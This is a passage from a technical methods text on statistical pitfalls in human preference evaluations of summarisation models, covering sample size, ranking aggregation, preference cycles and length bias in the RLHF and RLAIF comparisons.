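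A preference rate depends only on the average response, so it is better to collect ratings on new posts than to add raters to the same ones, as long as there are enough new posts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) appears to contradict this, since its simulations favour fewer items with as many as 100 responses each. But those simulations test how closely each model's responses match those of a pool of people, and some measures of that match depend on the whole spread of opinion about an item, which can't be estimated from a single response. A team still needs several raters on some posts to measure agreement.

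Votes by the same rater on different posts are also correlated. If one of five raters always favours the more detailed summary, that habit affects a fifth of all votes, and adding posts does not reduce that share. If the rates at which individual raters choose A have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 3.6 points with five raters, however many posts they judge.

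Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how significance tests change when they account for which rater gave each rating. They used a dataset where 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations for safety, and simulated comparisons between a model and a slightly worse copy. For one measure, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation left out rater identity and 0.045 when it included it. On a second dataset, where raters worked through comments in batches of 20, several measures needed five times as many ratings to reach significance once the simulation included the batches. These were ratings of safety and toxicity rather than choices between summaries, so the size of the effects may not carry over, but preference evaluations have the same structure. Using many raters helps, as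 in *Command A*, where an evaluation of 800 samples involved 65 raters on average.

### How many comparisons are enough

Before collecting votes, a team can calculate how many it needs. If the true rate is $0.5 + \delta$, the required number of independent comparisons is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}.$$

$\alpha$ is the accepted risk of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Each $z$ is the matching quantile of the normal distribution. With $\alpha$ at 5% and power at 80%, the numerator is about 7.85.

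| True rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power | Posts for 80% power, three raters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 | 120 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 | 470 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 | 2,900 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.4 between votes on the same post. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a lead one fifth as large takes 25 times as many comparisons. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, a team also has to collect about a quarter more to get the same number of decisive votes.

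Human evaluations have often been much smaller than this. According to a survey cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), the median human evaluation of generated text covered 100 items. With 100 independent comparisons, the true rate has to be about 64% for an 80% chance of detection, and a true rate of 60% would go undetected about half the time. For summarisation, Liu and colleagues (2022) similarly found that the usual samples of 50 to 100 texts could reliably separate only systems that were far apart, and that even 500 texts gave a power of only about 50% for close systems. Another way to look for an adequate sample size is to resample existing judgements, as in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024).

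*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviewed 97 human-rater experiments from one 2019 conference and found that only 24% reported any significance test.

Small evaluations also exaggerate the differences they find. With 100 comparisons, a result has to reach about 60% to be significant. If a method's true rate is 55%, every significant result in its favour will show at least twice its true lead. When researchers publish mainly their significant results, the published rates will be too high on average.

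Wilson Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive votes and putting the observed lead into the formula. In his worked example, a 56% rate from 50 votes implies that the full study needs about 731 votes. This estimate is shaky because the standard error of a rate from 50 votes is 7 points, more than the 6-point lead in the example, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 65%. A pilot can identify a very large difference, but for smaller ones it is better to decide in advance what lead is worth detecting and plan for that.

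### Why 50% does not show that two methods are equal

A preference rate near 50% can mean several things, though it is often reported as a draw. The simplest explanation is that the evaluation was too small to detect a difference. If each method wins 50 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 60%. A test of this size would miss a true rate of 52% about 93% of the time. Wilson Lee writes that inconclusive evaluations "are not evidence of model equivalence".

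To argue that two methods are equally preferred, researchers need to choose a margin around 50% that is small enough to ignore and show that the whole confidence interval for the preference rate lies within it. If the observed rate is exactly 50%, a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 52% requires about 2,400 independent comparisons.

Even a very precise preference rate of 50% is an average that can conceal large differences between types of post or between raters. One method might win 80% of the time on posts about relationships and 20% on everything else, which gives 50% if the two groups are the same size. A user who summarises only posts about relationships would then have a strong reason to choose that method. Half of the raters might also consistently prefer A and the other half B. Breaking the votes down by type of post and by rater can reveal these patterns, but each group needs a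 large enough sample.

When raters can't call a tie, a preference rate near 50% can mean that the two models' summaries are nearly identical and raters are guessing, or that the summaries are very different but equally popular. A tie option helps distinguish these cases. The first might give 5 wins, 5 losses and 90 ties, and the second 45 wins, 45 losses and 10 ties. The difference matters when deciding whether to replace one method with the other.

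### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues based much of their case for RLAIF on a result of this kind. Three raters saw each post with summaries from several policies, such as SFT, RLHF and RLAIF, and ranked the summaries from best to worst without ties. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so a rater who put RLAIF first, RLHF second and SFT third cast one vote for RLAIF over RLHF, one for RLAIF over SFT and one for RLHF over SFT.

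This procedure gave preference rates over SFT of 71% for RLAIF and 73% for RLHF, before any correction for length. RLAIF and RLHF each won 50% of the comparisons with each other. RLAIF won 79% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, and RLHF won 80%.

The paper has results for several variants too. In same-size RLAIF, the model that labels the training comparisons is no larger than the policy. In direct RLAIF, there is no reward model, and the labelling model scores each summary from 1 to 10 during training. The researchers also tried training the reward model on human and AI labels together, and compared AI labels made with a basic prompt to labels made with a detailed one. These are the significance tests they report for summarisation:

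| Result tested | Outcome |
|---|---|
| RLAIF 71% and RLHF 73%, each against SFT | No significant difference |
| RLAIF against RLHF, 50% | Not significantly different from 50% |
| RLAIF 71% and same-size RLAIF 68%, each against SFT | No significant difference (p = 0.07) |
| Direct RLAIF 74% and same-size RLAIF 68%, each against SFT | Significant |
| Direct RLAIF against same-size RLAIF, 60% | Significant |
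| Combined labels 71% and RLHF 74%, each against SFT | No significant difference |
| Detailed prompt against basic prompt, 59% | Significant |

Readers need to know how many votes each rate is based on to judge how much the non-significant results mean, but Lee and colleagues do not report this for any pair. They give only a total of about 2,000 rated posts and conversations across all their experiments, including two dialogue tasks. They also do not explain whether their tests allowed for three raters judging the same post.

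A p-value of 0.07 for the gap between 71% and 68% suggests that each rate is based on about 1,500 independent votes, although the percentages are rounded, so anything from about 900 to 3,500 would fit. This comparison is unlikely to have used 1,500 separate posts, since that would be most of the total. About 500 posts with three votes each is more plausible, in which case the test probably treated every vote as independent.

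If votes on the same post are correlated, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes. With a correlation of 0.4, 1,500 votes are equivalent to about 830 independent ones. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.6 to 0.7, which for three raters means an average rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.55 between pairs of raters. This makes 0.4 a reasonable guess, though perhaps slightly high, because part of the agreement comes from everyone ranking SFT low.

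On these assumptions, the p-value for 71% against 68% rises from 0.07 to about 0.18. The gap between 74% and 68% is still significant, with a p-value below 0.01, and the 60% and 59% rates are still significantly above 50%. Raters also clearly preferred both RLAIF and RLHF to SFT.

The 50% preference rate between RLAIF and RLHF would have an interval of about 47% to 53%, which rules out a 55% preference for either method but not a 52% one. Lee and colleagues call the two "equally preferred", which is fair if it means equal to within a few points for these raters and posts.

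The separate comparisons with SFT are a less direct way to compare the two methods. Since raters ranked all the summaries of a post together, the 71% and 73% rates are based on the same SFT summaries, and an unusually bad one raises both rates. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item, which removes the shared noise. If the errors in the two rates have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the standard error of the gap by about 30%.

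The 50% preference rate also does not measure how the two methods' summaries differ. Lee and colleagues read examples and found that the methods often produced similar summaries, so some of the forced choices were probably close to guesses. They also noticed that the methods sometimes seemed to have different weaknesses, and had raters rank 70 pairs separately on accuracy, coverage and coherence. The differences were not significant, but with 70 independent comparisons, a method would need a true preference rate of about 67% on one of these qualities for the difference to have an 80% chance of being detected.

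## Turning many pairwise rates into one ranking

A preference rate compares two methods, but papers usually test more than two, so researchers have to combine several rates into one ranking. Every common way to combine them can rank a method first even though another method beats it head to head.

Suppose raters prefer method A to an SFT model S 80% of the time, method B to S 70% of the time, and B to A 58% of the time.

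### Comparing every method with one baseline

The cheapest design compares each method only with a shared baseline, usually an SFT model or the reference summaries. In the example, this ranks A first because A beats S 80% of the time and B beats S 70% of the time, even though B wins most direct comparisons with A. These three rates can easily occur together. B might write excellent summaries for 58% of posts and poor ones for the rest, while A writes decent summaries throughout. B then wins most comparisons with A, but its poor summaries often lose even to S.

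In experiments on TL;DR, Munos and colleagues trained 13 policies from one SFT model, one with RLHF and the others with variants of their own approach. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge all 14 models against each other. The RLHF policy had the highest win rate against the SFT model, at 99.0%. A policy labelled MD1 won 98.2% of its comparisons with the SFT model but beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. The SFT model was too weak a baseline to separate the better policies. All 13 beat it in 94% to 99% of comparisons, whereas the other twelve had win rates from 15% to 60% against the RLHF policy.

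The choice of baseline can therefore decide the ranking, as *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found with language-model judges.

### Averaging over all opponents

If a team has compared every pair, it can rank each method by its mean preference rate over all the others. B then leads A by 64% to 61%. But now suppose someone enters an exact copy of S:

| Method | Against A | Against B | Against S | Mean without the copy | Mean with the copy |
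|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 42% | 80% | 61% | 67% |
| B | 58% | – | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| S | 20% | 30% | – | 25% | 33% |

A moves into first place, although no rater has changed their mind about any summary. The copy doubles the weight of the opponent that A beats most easily.

Real evaluations often include policies that are nearly copies of each other. Eight of the 14 policies that Munos and colleagues compared come from one algorithm run with different values of a single parameter. Averaging each policy's win rate over its 13 opponents moves the RLHF policy from first place to fifth, at 59%, and puts MD1 first, at 66%. A different selection of variants would have given different averages.

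The mean is even less reliable when methods face different opponents, or the same ones at different frequencies. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, gives an example with four systems in which the better system wins every comparison. Three of the second-best system's five comparisons are against the best system, so it scores 2/5. Two of the third-best system's four comparisons are against the worst system, so it scores 2/4 and ranks above the second-best.

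### Borda counts and the medical summarisation study

The Borda count comes from elections. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. If every rater ranks every method, the Borda order is the same as the order by mean preference rate, because each point is one rater's preference for a method over one other method. The Borda order therefore depends on which other methods are included, just as the order by mean preference rate does.

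*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova et al., 2023) used a Borda count to combine pairwise choices between six systems that summarised the evidence for medical literature reviews. Five raters saw a review's published conclusions and two systems' summaries, and said which summary reflected the conclusions more accurately, or that neither did. For each rater, the researchers ranked the systems by number of wins, then gave a system 5 points for each first place, 4 for each second and so on.

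This gives every rater equal weight, including one who made half as many comparisons as the others. It also discards the margins, so a narrow win earns as many points as an easy one. Because the researchers counted wins instead of calculating rates, a system that appeared more often had more chances to score.

To test how stable the final ranking was, Wang and colleagues resampled each rater's choices 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking each time. The Spearman correlation with the original ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.716 with a standard deviation of 0.197. Swapping first place with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth would give 0.83, so a typical resample changed the order more than that. The 452 comparisons covered 15 pairs of systems, or about 30 per pair. The resampling kept the same five raters, so it leaves out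 the uncertainty from choosing a different panel. The researchers used this ranking as a standard for judging automatic measures such as ROUGE, so some of the disagreement they report could be noise in the human ranking.

A Borda count doesn't always rank the Condorcet winner (the method that beats every other method head to head) first. In the example, B is the Condorcet winner with or without the copy of S, but A gets more points than B when the copy is included.

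### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models apply to single summaries, can also rank whole methods. It gives each method $i$ one score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Researchers fit the scores to the votes in the same way as a reward model, and only the differences between scores matter.

Giving each method a single score is a strong assumption, because it means that odds multiply. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C six to one, or 86% of the time. The model can therefore estimate a rate for two methods that nobody has compared, and it can correct for differences in the strength of each method's opponents. These properties make the model useful for public leaderboards, where the comparisons are uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena relies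 on it to rank models that have never been compared directly. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people vote on browser games written by coding agents, converts the scores into an expected win rate against an average opponent and reports the raw share of wins beside it.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as the mean rate, because the fitted scores reproduce each method's total number of wins. So it also puts B first in the example, and A first once the copy is added. With the copy, the fitted scores predict that A beats B 51% of the time, although B won 58% of those votes. No set of scores could fit all three rates, because A's 80% and B's 70% against S imply that A beats B 63% of the time.

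Adding opponents can't reverse the order of two methods if the scoring model fits the pairwise rates exactly and the comparisons are balanced. When the fit isn't exact, each method's score depends on which other methods were compared. Munos and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models, whose fitted scores depend on which outputs the training data contained.

In the human comparisons that Lee and colleagues collected on TL;DR, raters preferred RLHF to SFT 73% of the time and RLAIF to SFT 71% of the time. These rates imply that RLHF should beat RLAIF in about 52% of direct comparisons. Raters actually split 50–50, a difference well within the likely margin of error.

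Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the multiplication rule on a far larger set of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that it fails for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts, so a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The researchers attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their strengths and faults, so that votes depend on the few details that differ.

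Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order. But policies trained from the same SFT model are also closely related, so Bradley–Terry scores may understate the gaps between alignment methods. This is a guess based on chatbot votes, and the effect could be different for summaries of under 48 tokens.

### A higher average score can still lose

Even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly for individual summaries, the policy with the higher average score can lose a head-to-head comparison. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three possible outputs, which score 0, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. One policy produces the lowest-scoring output two thirds of the time and the highest-scoring one otherwise, averaging 0.73. The other always produces the middle output and averages 0.69, but it wins slightly more than half of the comparisons.

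The steady policy beats the lowest-scoring output with probability 2/3 and the highest with probability 2/11. Its preference rate is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{11} = \frac{50}{99},$$

so the policy with the higher average loses by 49 to 50 out of 99. An output that is far better than its opponent raises the average a lot, but it can still win only one comparison.

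The margin here is tiny, but it can be much larger. If the uneven policy's outputs score 0 two thirds of the time and 12 otherwise, it averages 4 but loses about 65% of its comparisons with a policy that always scores 3.9. RLHF trains policies to increase average reward, while papers usually report the preference rate.

### How consistent raters produce a cycle

In the example with A, B and S, the head-to-head results at least agree on an order: B, then A, then S. Sometimes there is no such order. Munos and colleagues give a case with three raters and three outputs, where each rater has a perfectly consistent ranking. One way to fill it in is with three summaries that differ as follows:

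| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | Worst | Middle |
| 2 | Middle | Best | Worst |
| 3 | Worst | Middle | Best |

The first rater cares most about coverage and ranks the three summaries 1, 2, 3. The second puts accuracy first and ranks them 2, 3, 1. The third wants brevity and ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three raters prefer summary 1 to summary 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Adding raters in the same proportions doesn't remove it.

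Raters prefer one summary to the other by two to one in every pair, yet each summary has a mean preference rate of 50%, and Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score. A reader who saw only the means or scores might think that raters couldn't tell the summaries apart. If the summaries were compared with a single baseline instead, the ranking would depend entirely on which summary was the baseline. Summary 3 would rank first against summary 1 and last against summary 2.

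Cycles can also arise when raters agree. Suppose they all rate each summary's quality identically on a scale from 1 to 9 and always choose the better one. One method produces summaries of quality 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second produces 1, 6 and 8, and a third produces 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5. Yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of the 9 possible pairings. Munos and colleagues took this example from a well-known puzzle about dice.

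A single rater's preferences can also form a cycle. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, warns that a vague criterion such as overall quality lets a rater judge one pair on one aspect and the next pair on another. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built several hundred cycles from existing ratings of chatbot answers by switching between qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers searched for these cases deliberately, so the cycles don't show how often real raters switch criteria. Asking each rater to rank all the summaries of a post at once, as Lee and colleagues did, rules out cycles within one rater's answers but not in the combined votes.

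### How common cycles are

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often human comparisons of summaries form cycles. The closest human evidence comes from machine translation. Lopez examined 25 sets of human judgements from an annual translation workshop and found that only nine were free of cycles. Eight of those nine came from contests with at most eight systems. In the worst case, with 24 systems translating from French to English, even the best possible ranking contradicted 61 judgements.

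Many of these cycles are probably noise. That contest had fewer than 30 judgements per pair on average, and many of the results that contradicted the best order had a margin of one vote. Among three equally good systems, random forced choices produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. Munos and colleagues' policies show an apparent cycle of this sort: RLHF beat a self-play policy 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat a third policy 51.2% of the time, and the third policy beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. Each rate had a margin of error of 2.3 points.

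In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight systems' summaries of 30 news articles. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic. Even these low rates left a third to a half of the articles with at least one cycle, because eight systems form 56 triples per article. Reversing judgements to remove the cycles did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones. The models assessed one quality at a time, so human raters giving an overall preference could well produce more cycles.

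Bakshi and colleagues also report that models designed to capture cycles predicted new Chatbot Arena votes hardly any better than models that ignore cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how raters' rankings vary, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. But that result is about a cycle existing somewhere among many responses, and a comparison of four methods may not contain one.

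For the handful of methods in a typical summarisation paper, dependence on the baseline or the set of opponents is probably a bigger practical problem than true cycles. Either dependence can reverse a result without any cycle, and none of these problems requires inconsistent raters. Lopez found a real example in an English–Czech contest, where the official score placed one system third even though it beat every other system head to head.

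Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find a cycle is weak evidence that there isn't one. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A wins at least half its comparisons with B, and B at least half with C, then A wins at least half with C. Toyoda's test assumes that this condition fails unless the data show otherwise. In the example with A, B and S, 100 comparisons per pair at the stated rates would be enough to pass at the 5% level, because A and B both clearly beat S. Three nearly tied methods would need far more comparisons.

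### What publishing every rate would fix

A team can avoid choosing a single ranking by publishing the full matrix of pairwise rates. Readers can then look up the pair they care about, check for a Condorcet winner, spot cycles, and recalculate the averages without near-copies. In the example, they would see B's 58% rate against A, whatever the headline ranking.

The main obstacle is the number of judgements required. Fourteen methods make 91 pairs, so at 2,000 judgements per pair, Munos and colleagues needed about 182,000, which is feasible with a language model but not with people. If a team could collect only 2,000 human comparisons in total, each pair would get about 22, with a margin of error of roughly 21 points. Comparing 13 methods with one baseline would give about 154 per pair and a margin of 8 points. Bradley–Terry scores are steadier than individual pairwise rates because they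 pool all the votes, but pooling introduces errors where the model doesn't fit.

A large matrix will also contain false differences. If all 14 methods were equally good, about four or five of the 91 pairs would look significantly different at the 5% level. Later, the translation workshop that Lopez studied stopped treating a total order as meaningful. Slides on its *translation task* describe recalculating the ranking on 1,000 resampled sets of judgements, dropping each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, and clustering the systems by their remaining range of ranks.

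A matrix of pairwise rates also has no clear winner when the preferences form a real cycle. Munos and colleagues propose finding a policy that no other policy beats, which may have to vary its output at random. In the three-rater example, producing each summary a third of the time gives a preference rate of 50% against any of them. This is a sensible training target, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose one summary, because for any choice, two thirds of the raters would prefer the same alternative.

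Each cell of the matrix is still an average, so it can hide differences between raters and between types of post, just as a single preference rate can.

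## How summary length affects the result

In most of the comparisons behind a preference matrix, models trained on human preferences write longer summaries than their baselines. If raters tend to prefer longer summaries, part of a method's preference rate comes from the length of its summaries, and the rate alone doesn't show how much.

Length affects judgements of most kinds of text, but it is especially awkward for summaries because they are meant to be brief, yet a longer one can cover more of the source. The TL;DR instructions asked raters to consider both brevity and coverage, but ranked essence first and conciseness fifth. A rater who follows that order should often pick the longer summary, provided that the extra words add information. In the wedding-planning example, summary A has 26 words and summary B has 14, and the difference is roughly the number of words A uses to describe the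 bridal party.

### How strongly raters favour longer summaries

To separate length from the quality of the policy, Stiennon and colleagues looked at pairs in which the same policy wrote both summaries. Raters showed a modest preference for length, choosing the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time on TL;DR, depending on the policy, and 62% of the time for news summaries by a model trained on news.

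The same team had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other raters to compare the two versions without knowing which had been edited. Raters preferred the edited version 89% of the time when the edit had made the summary longer, but only 76% of the time when it had made it shorter. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality, since adding a missing fact often improves a summary more than cutting a clumsy phrase.

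The larger reward model had a wider gap on the same edits, at 89% and 66%. Since training pushes a policy towards whatever its reward model overrates, this gap helps explain why the RLHF policies ended up writing near the top of the permitted length range. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews later work, describes how RLHF amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

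Recent evidence from outside summarisation is mixed on how much length affects human preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses in human data, too weak to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution*, however, reviews large-scale crowd votes in which length was one of the dominant style features and controlling for it substantially changed the models' ranking. Language models acting as judges also tend to rank longer answers higher, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found for medical questions.

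These findings are compatible because length can predict individual choices poorly and still shift an average if one method's summaries are nearly always longer.

### Estimating the rate at equal length

Stiennon and colleagues estimated what the preference rate would have been if both summaries had been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons, using the identities of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. One can write this as

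$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores for the policies, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the length effect. This is the Bradley–Terry model for whole methods with one extra term. When the lengths are equal, their ratio is one, its logarithm is zero and the extra term disappears. The length-controlled preference rate is therefore $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$.

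Correcting for length lowered the RLHF models' win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and the SFT model of the same size. The smaller RLHF model won 61% of its comparisons before the correction, so losing 5 points removes nearly half of its lead over 50%.

Lee and colleagues applied a similar correction and found a much larger effect. Their RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and their RLHF summaries 161, which is 24% and 22% longer than the SFT baseline's 132. The last column below gives the share of each win rate's lead over 50% that the correction removes.

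| Comparison | Raw rate | Length-controlled rate | Share of lead removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 57% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 52% |
| Same-size RLAIF against SFT | 68% | 59% | 50% |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 38% |
| Direct RLAIF against same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% | 40% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | – |

After controlling for summary length, RLAIF's lead over SFT falls from 21 points to 9, and RLHF's from 23 points to 11. Lee and colleagues correctly conclude that both methods still beat SFT by similar margins, but each lead shrinks by more than half.

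Correcting for length also changes how the variants compare. Same-size RLAIF, which uses a smaller labelling model, is 3 points behind ordinary RLAIF in raw win rates against SFT but equals it after the correction. Direct RLAIF, which has no reward model, keeps more of its lead over SFT than any other method in the table.

On the helpful-dialogue task, the same correction removed only 2 or 3 points. This fits the idea that length matters more for summaries, although the size of the reduction also depends on how much the responses differed in length. The team excluded another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, because neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on SFT after the correction.

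Length affected Lee and colleagues' preference rates much more than Stiennon and colleagues', and it isn't clear why. The two teams used different baselines, raters, models and regressions.

### Where the correction can go wrong

Both regressions assume that a summary's odds of being preferred keep improving as it gets longer relative to its rival, which can't be true indefinitely. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of people and language models judging multilingual answers, found that the preference for the longer answer grew with the gap in length, then weakened once the gap passed 100 words. TL;DR summaries are too short for gaps of that size, but extra words may also stop helping them at some smaller gap.

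Lee and colleagues used the plain ratio of the lengths instead of its logarithm, which can bias the estimate. Suppose policy A's summaries are twice as long as policy B's on half of the posts and half as long on the rest, and raters choose the longer summary 60% of the time, so neither policy has an advantage. The log ratios are equal and opposite, and a regression on them correctly gives A a 50% win rate at equal length. The plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, are not equally far from 1, and a regression on them gives A only 47%. If the analyst swaps the labels, B gets 47% instead.

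Real summaries probably differ less in length than this, so the distortion should be smaller. It could still partly explain why RLAIF's win rate against RLHF fell by 3 points after the length correction, even though their average lengths differed by only 2%. The corrected 47% is weak evidence that people prefer RLHF at equal length.

A regression also depends on overlap between the two methods' summary lengths. If one policy always writes 45 tokens and the other always writes 30, no pair compares summaries of equal length, so the estimate of what raters would choose at equal length comes entirely from the assumed curve. Stiennon and colleagues filtered the TL;DR posts by reference summary length partly to ensure enough overlap with the lengths of their RLHF policies' summaries.

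They had no such overlap in length when they tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles, where the RLHF summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news. The team switched to scores from 1 to 7 and estimated how much each model's score rose per 100 extra characters. The smaller RLHF model averaged 4.86 at 166 characters and gained 1.28 per 100 characters. The larger one averaged 5.25 at 175 characters and gained 0.87. Extending both lines to 314 characters, the average length of the reference summaries, gives 6.75 for the smaller model and 6.46 for the larger, which reverses their order. The smaller model's line would pass the top of the scale at about 333 characters.

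The researchers didn't extend the estimate this far and wrote only that their models would probably score better with longer summaries. A fitted line is unreliable outside its data, and 314 characters is almost five standard deviations above the smaller model's average length. The estimated gain per 100 characters also varied from 0.14 to 1.28 across the policies and baselines in the news evaluation. If it varies even roughly as much on TL;DR, a single $\gamma$ for every policy is a rough approximation.

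Even where the lengths overlap, the pairs of equal length may be unusual. When RLHF summaries are normally longer than SFT summaries, those pairs will tend to come from posts where the RLHF summary was unusually short or the SFT summary unusually long. The length-corrected rate depends heavily on such posts, and the methods may compare differently on the others.

### Bias or part of quality

A more fundamental objection, which applies even to a perfect regression, is that correcting for length treats it as separate from quality and merely correlated with it. A summary may be better because it is longer.

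Length can be considered a bias because padding wastes readers' time and can make a summary look more thorough than it is. Hu and colleagues suggest that raters may find a longer summary more credible and choose it without checking its content. A method could then win more comparisons by producing longer summaries, without summarising any better.

The best-known experiment on this side replaced the reward model with a ruler. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies with PPO on a reward that depended only on length:

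$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. They then compared the results with ordinary PPO, which used a learned reward model. On a question-answering task, the length-only policy won 56% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and ordinary PPO won 58%. On multi-turn dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%, and on technical questions they were 59% and 58%. A reward that ignored content had reproduced nearly all the apparent benefit of learning from preferences.

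None of these tasks was summarisation, and the judges were language models simulating human annotators, which may have length biases of their own. On the question-answering task, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, against 100 for SFT. Taking the longest of eight SFT answers raised the average to 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48% of the time, which suggests that the judges weren't simply rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. They accept that optimising for length may be legitimate when longer answers give more information.

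The TL;DR results give some support to the view that longer summaries can be better because they cover more. When raters scored summaries separately on several qualities, the RLHF models beat the SFT models on all of them, especially coverage, and models with higher coverage also had higher overall scores. If training made the summaries longer, the length let them cover more, and raters wanted that coverage, then length is a mediator, a step in the chain from cause to effect, and holding it fixed removes a real part of the improvement.

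Researchers working on reward models have run into a version of this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that balancing the training data by length made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favour the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims for a reward model that gives no extra credit for length when correctness is fixed, which is a narrower goal than neutrality about length. The researchers test this on maths questions with concise correct answers, verbose correct answers and incorrect ones.

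Raters could compare a summary with a padded copy that contains nothing new. This would show how much of their preference for longer summaries is a response to length alone. Stiennon and colleagues tried a crude version of this test on their reward models by comparing a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model preferred the single title 85% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58% of the time.

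The raw and length-controlled win rates are best read together, because the raw rate includes all the benefits of a method's extra length and the length-controlled rate excludes them. If the regression is sound, the win rate of Lee and colleagues' RLHF over SFT would be between 61% and 73% after removing the effect of length that adds no useful coverage. The lower figure is more relevant to someone whose summaries must fit in 130 characters. Stiennon and colleagues describe the trade-off between length and coverage as an arbitrary decision, and the length-controlled rate is best seen as an estimate of how often RLHF would win if both methods used the same trade-off.

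### Controlling length before raters judge

One alternative to a statistical correction is to change the question so that length doesn't influence the votes. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, told raters to judge each summary for the length at which it was written. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other had 200, raters were to treat those lengths as budgets and say which summary had used its budget better. The team wanted to avoid training models that always wrote the longest summary allowed. They found that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality, and they made no statistical correction.

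For the wedding post, this means asking whether A is better for a 26-word summary than B is for a 14-word one. Mentioning the bridal party now counts less in A's favour, because A had almost twice the space, and the invented doubt about trying on dresses looks like a poor use of that space. Some of the four raters who chose A might well have chosen B instead.

The budget question, which asks how good a summary is for its length, is harder to answer because raters have to imagine what a good summary of each length would look like. It also doesn't reward choosing a sensible length. A one-line summary that is perfect for its length could beat a fuller one with a small flaw, even if every reader would prefer the fuller one. Wu and colleagues handled length separately, setting hard limits of 128 to 384 tokens depending on how much of the book a summary covered, and giving the people who wrote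 example summaries a range of target lengths.

Another option is to keep the usual question but compare only summaries of similar length, which needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect. Stiennon and colleagues plotted the preference rate against summary length and found that the larger RLHF model beat both the SFT model of the same size and the reference summaries at every length. This is stronger evidence than their regression that length alone didn't explain the result. Singhal and colleagues made a similar check on reward scores by grouping outputs into 20-token bands, but found that within bands only 2% of the reward gain from PPO remained on the question-answering task and 27% on dialogue, though 53% remained on technical questions.

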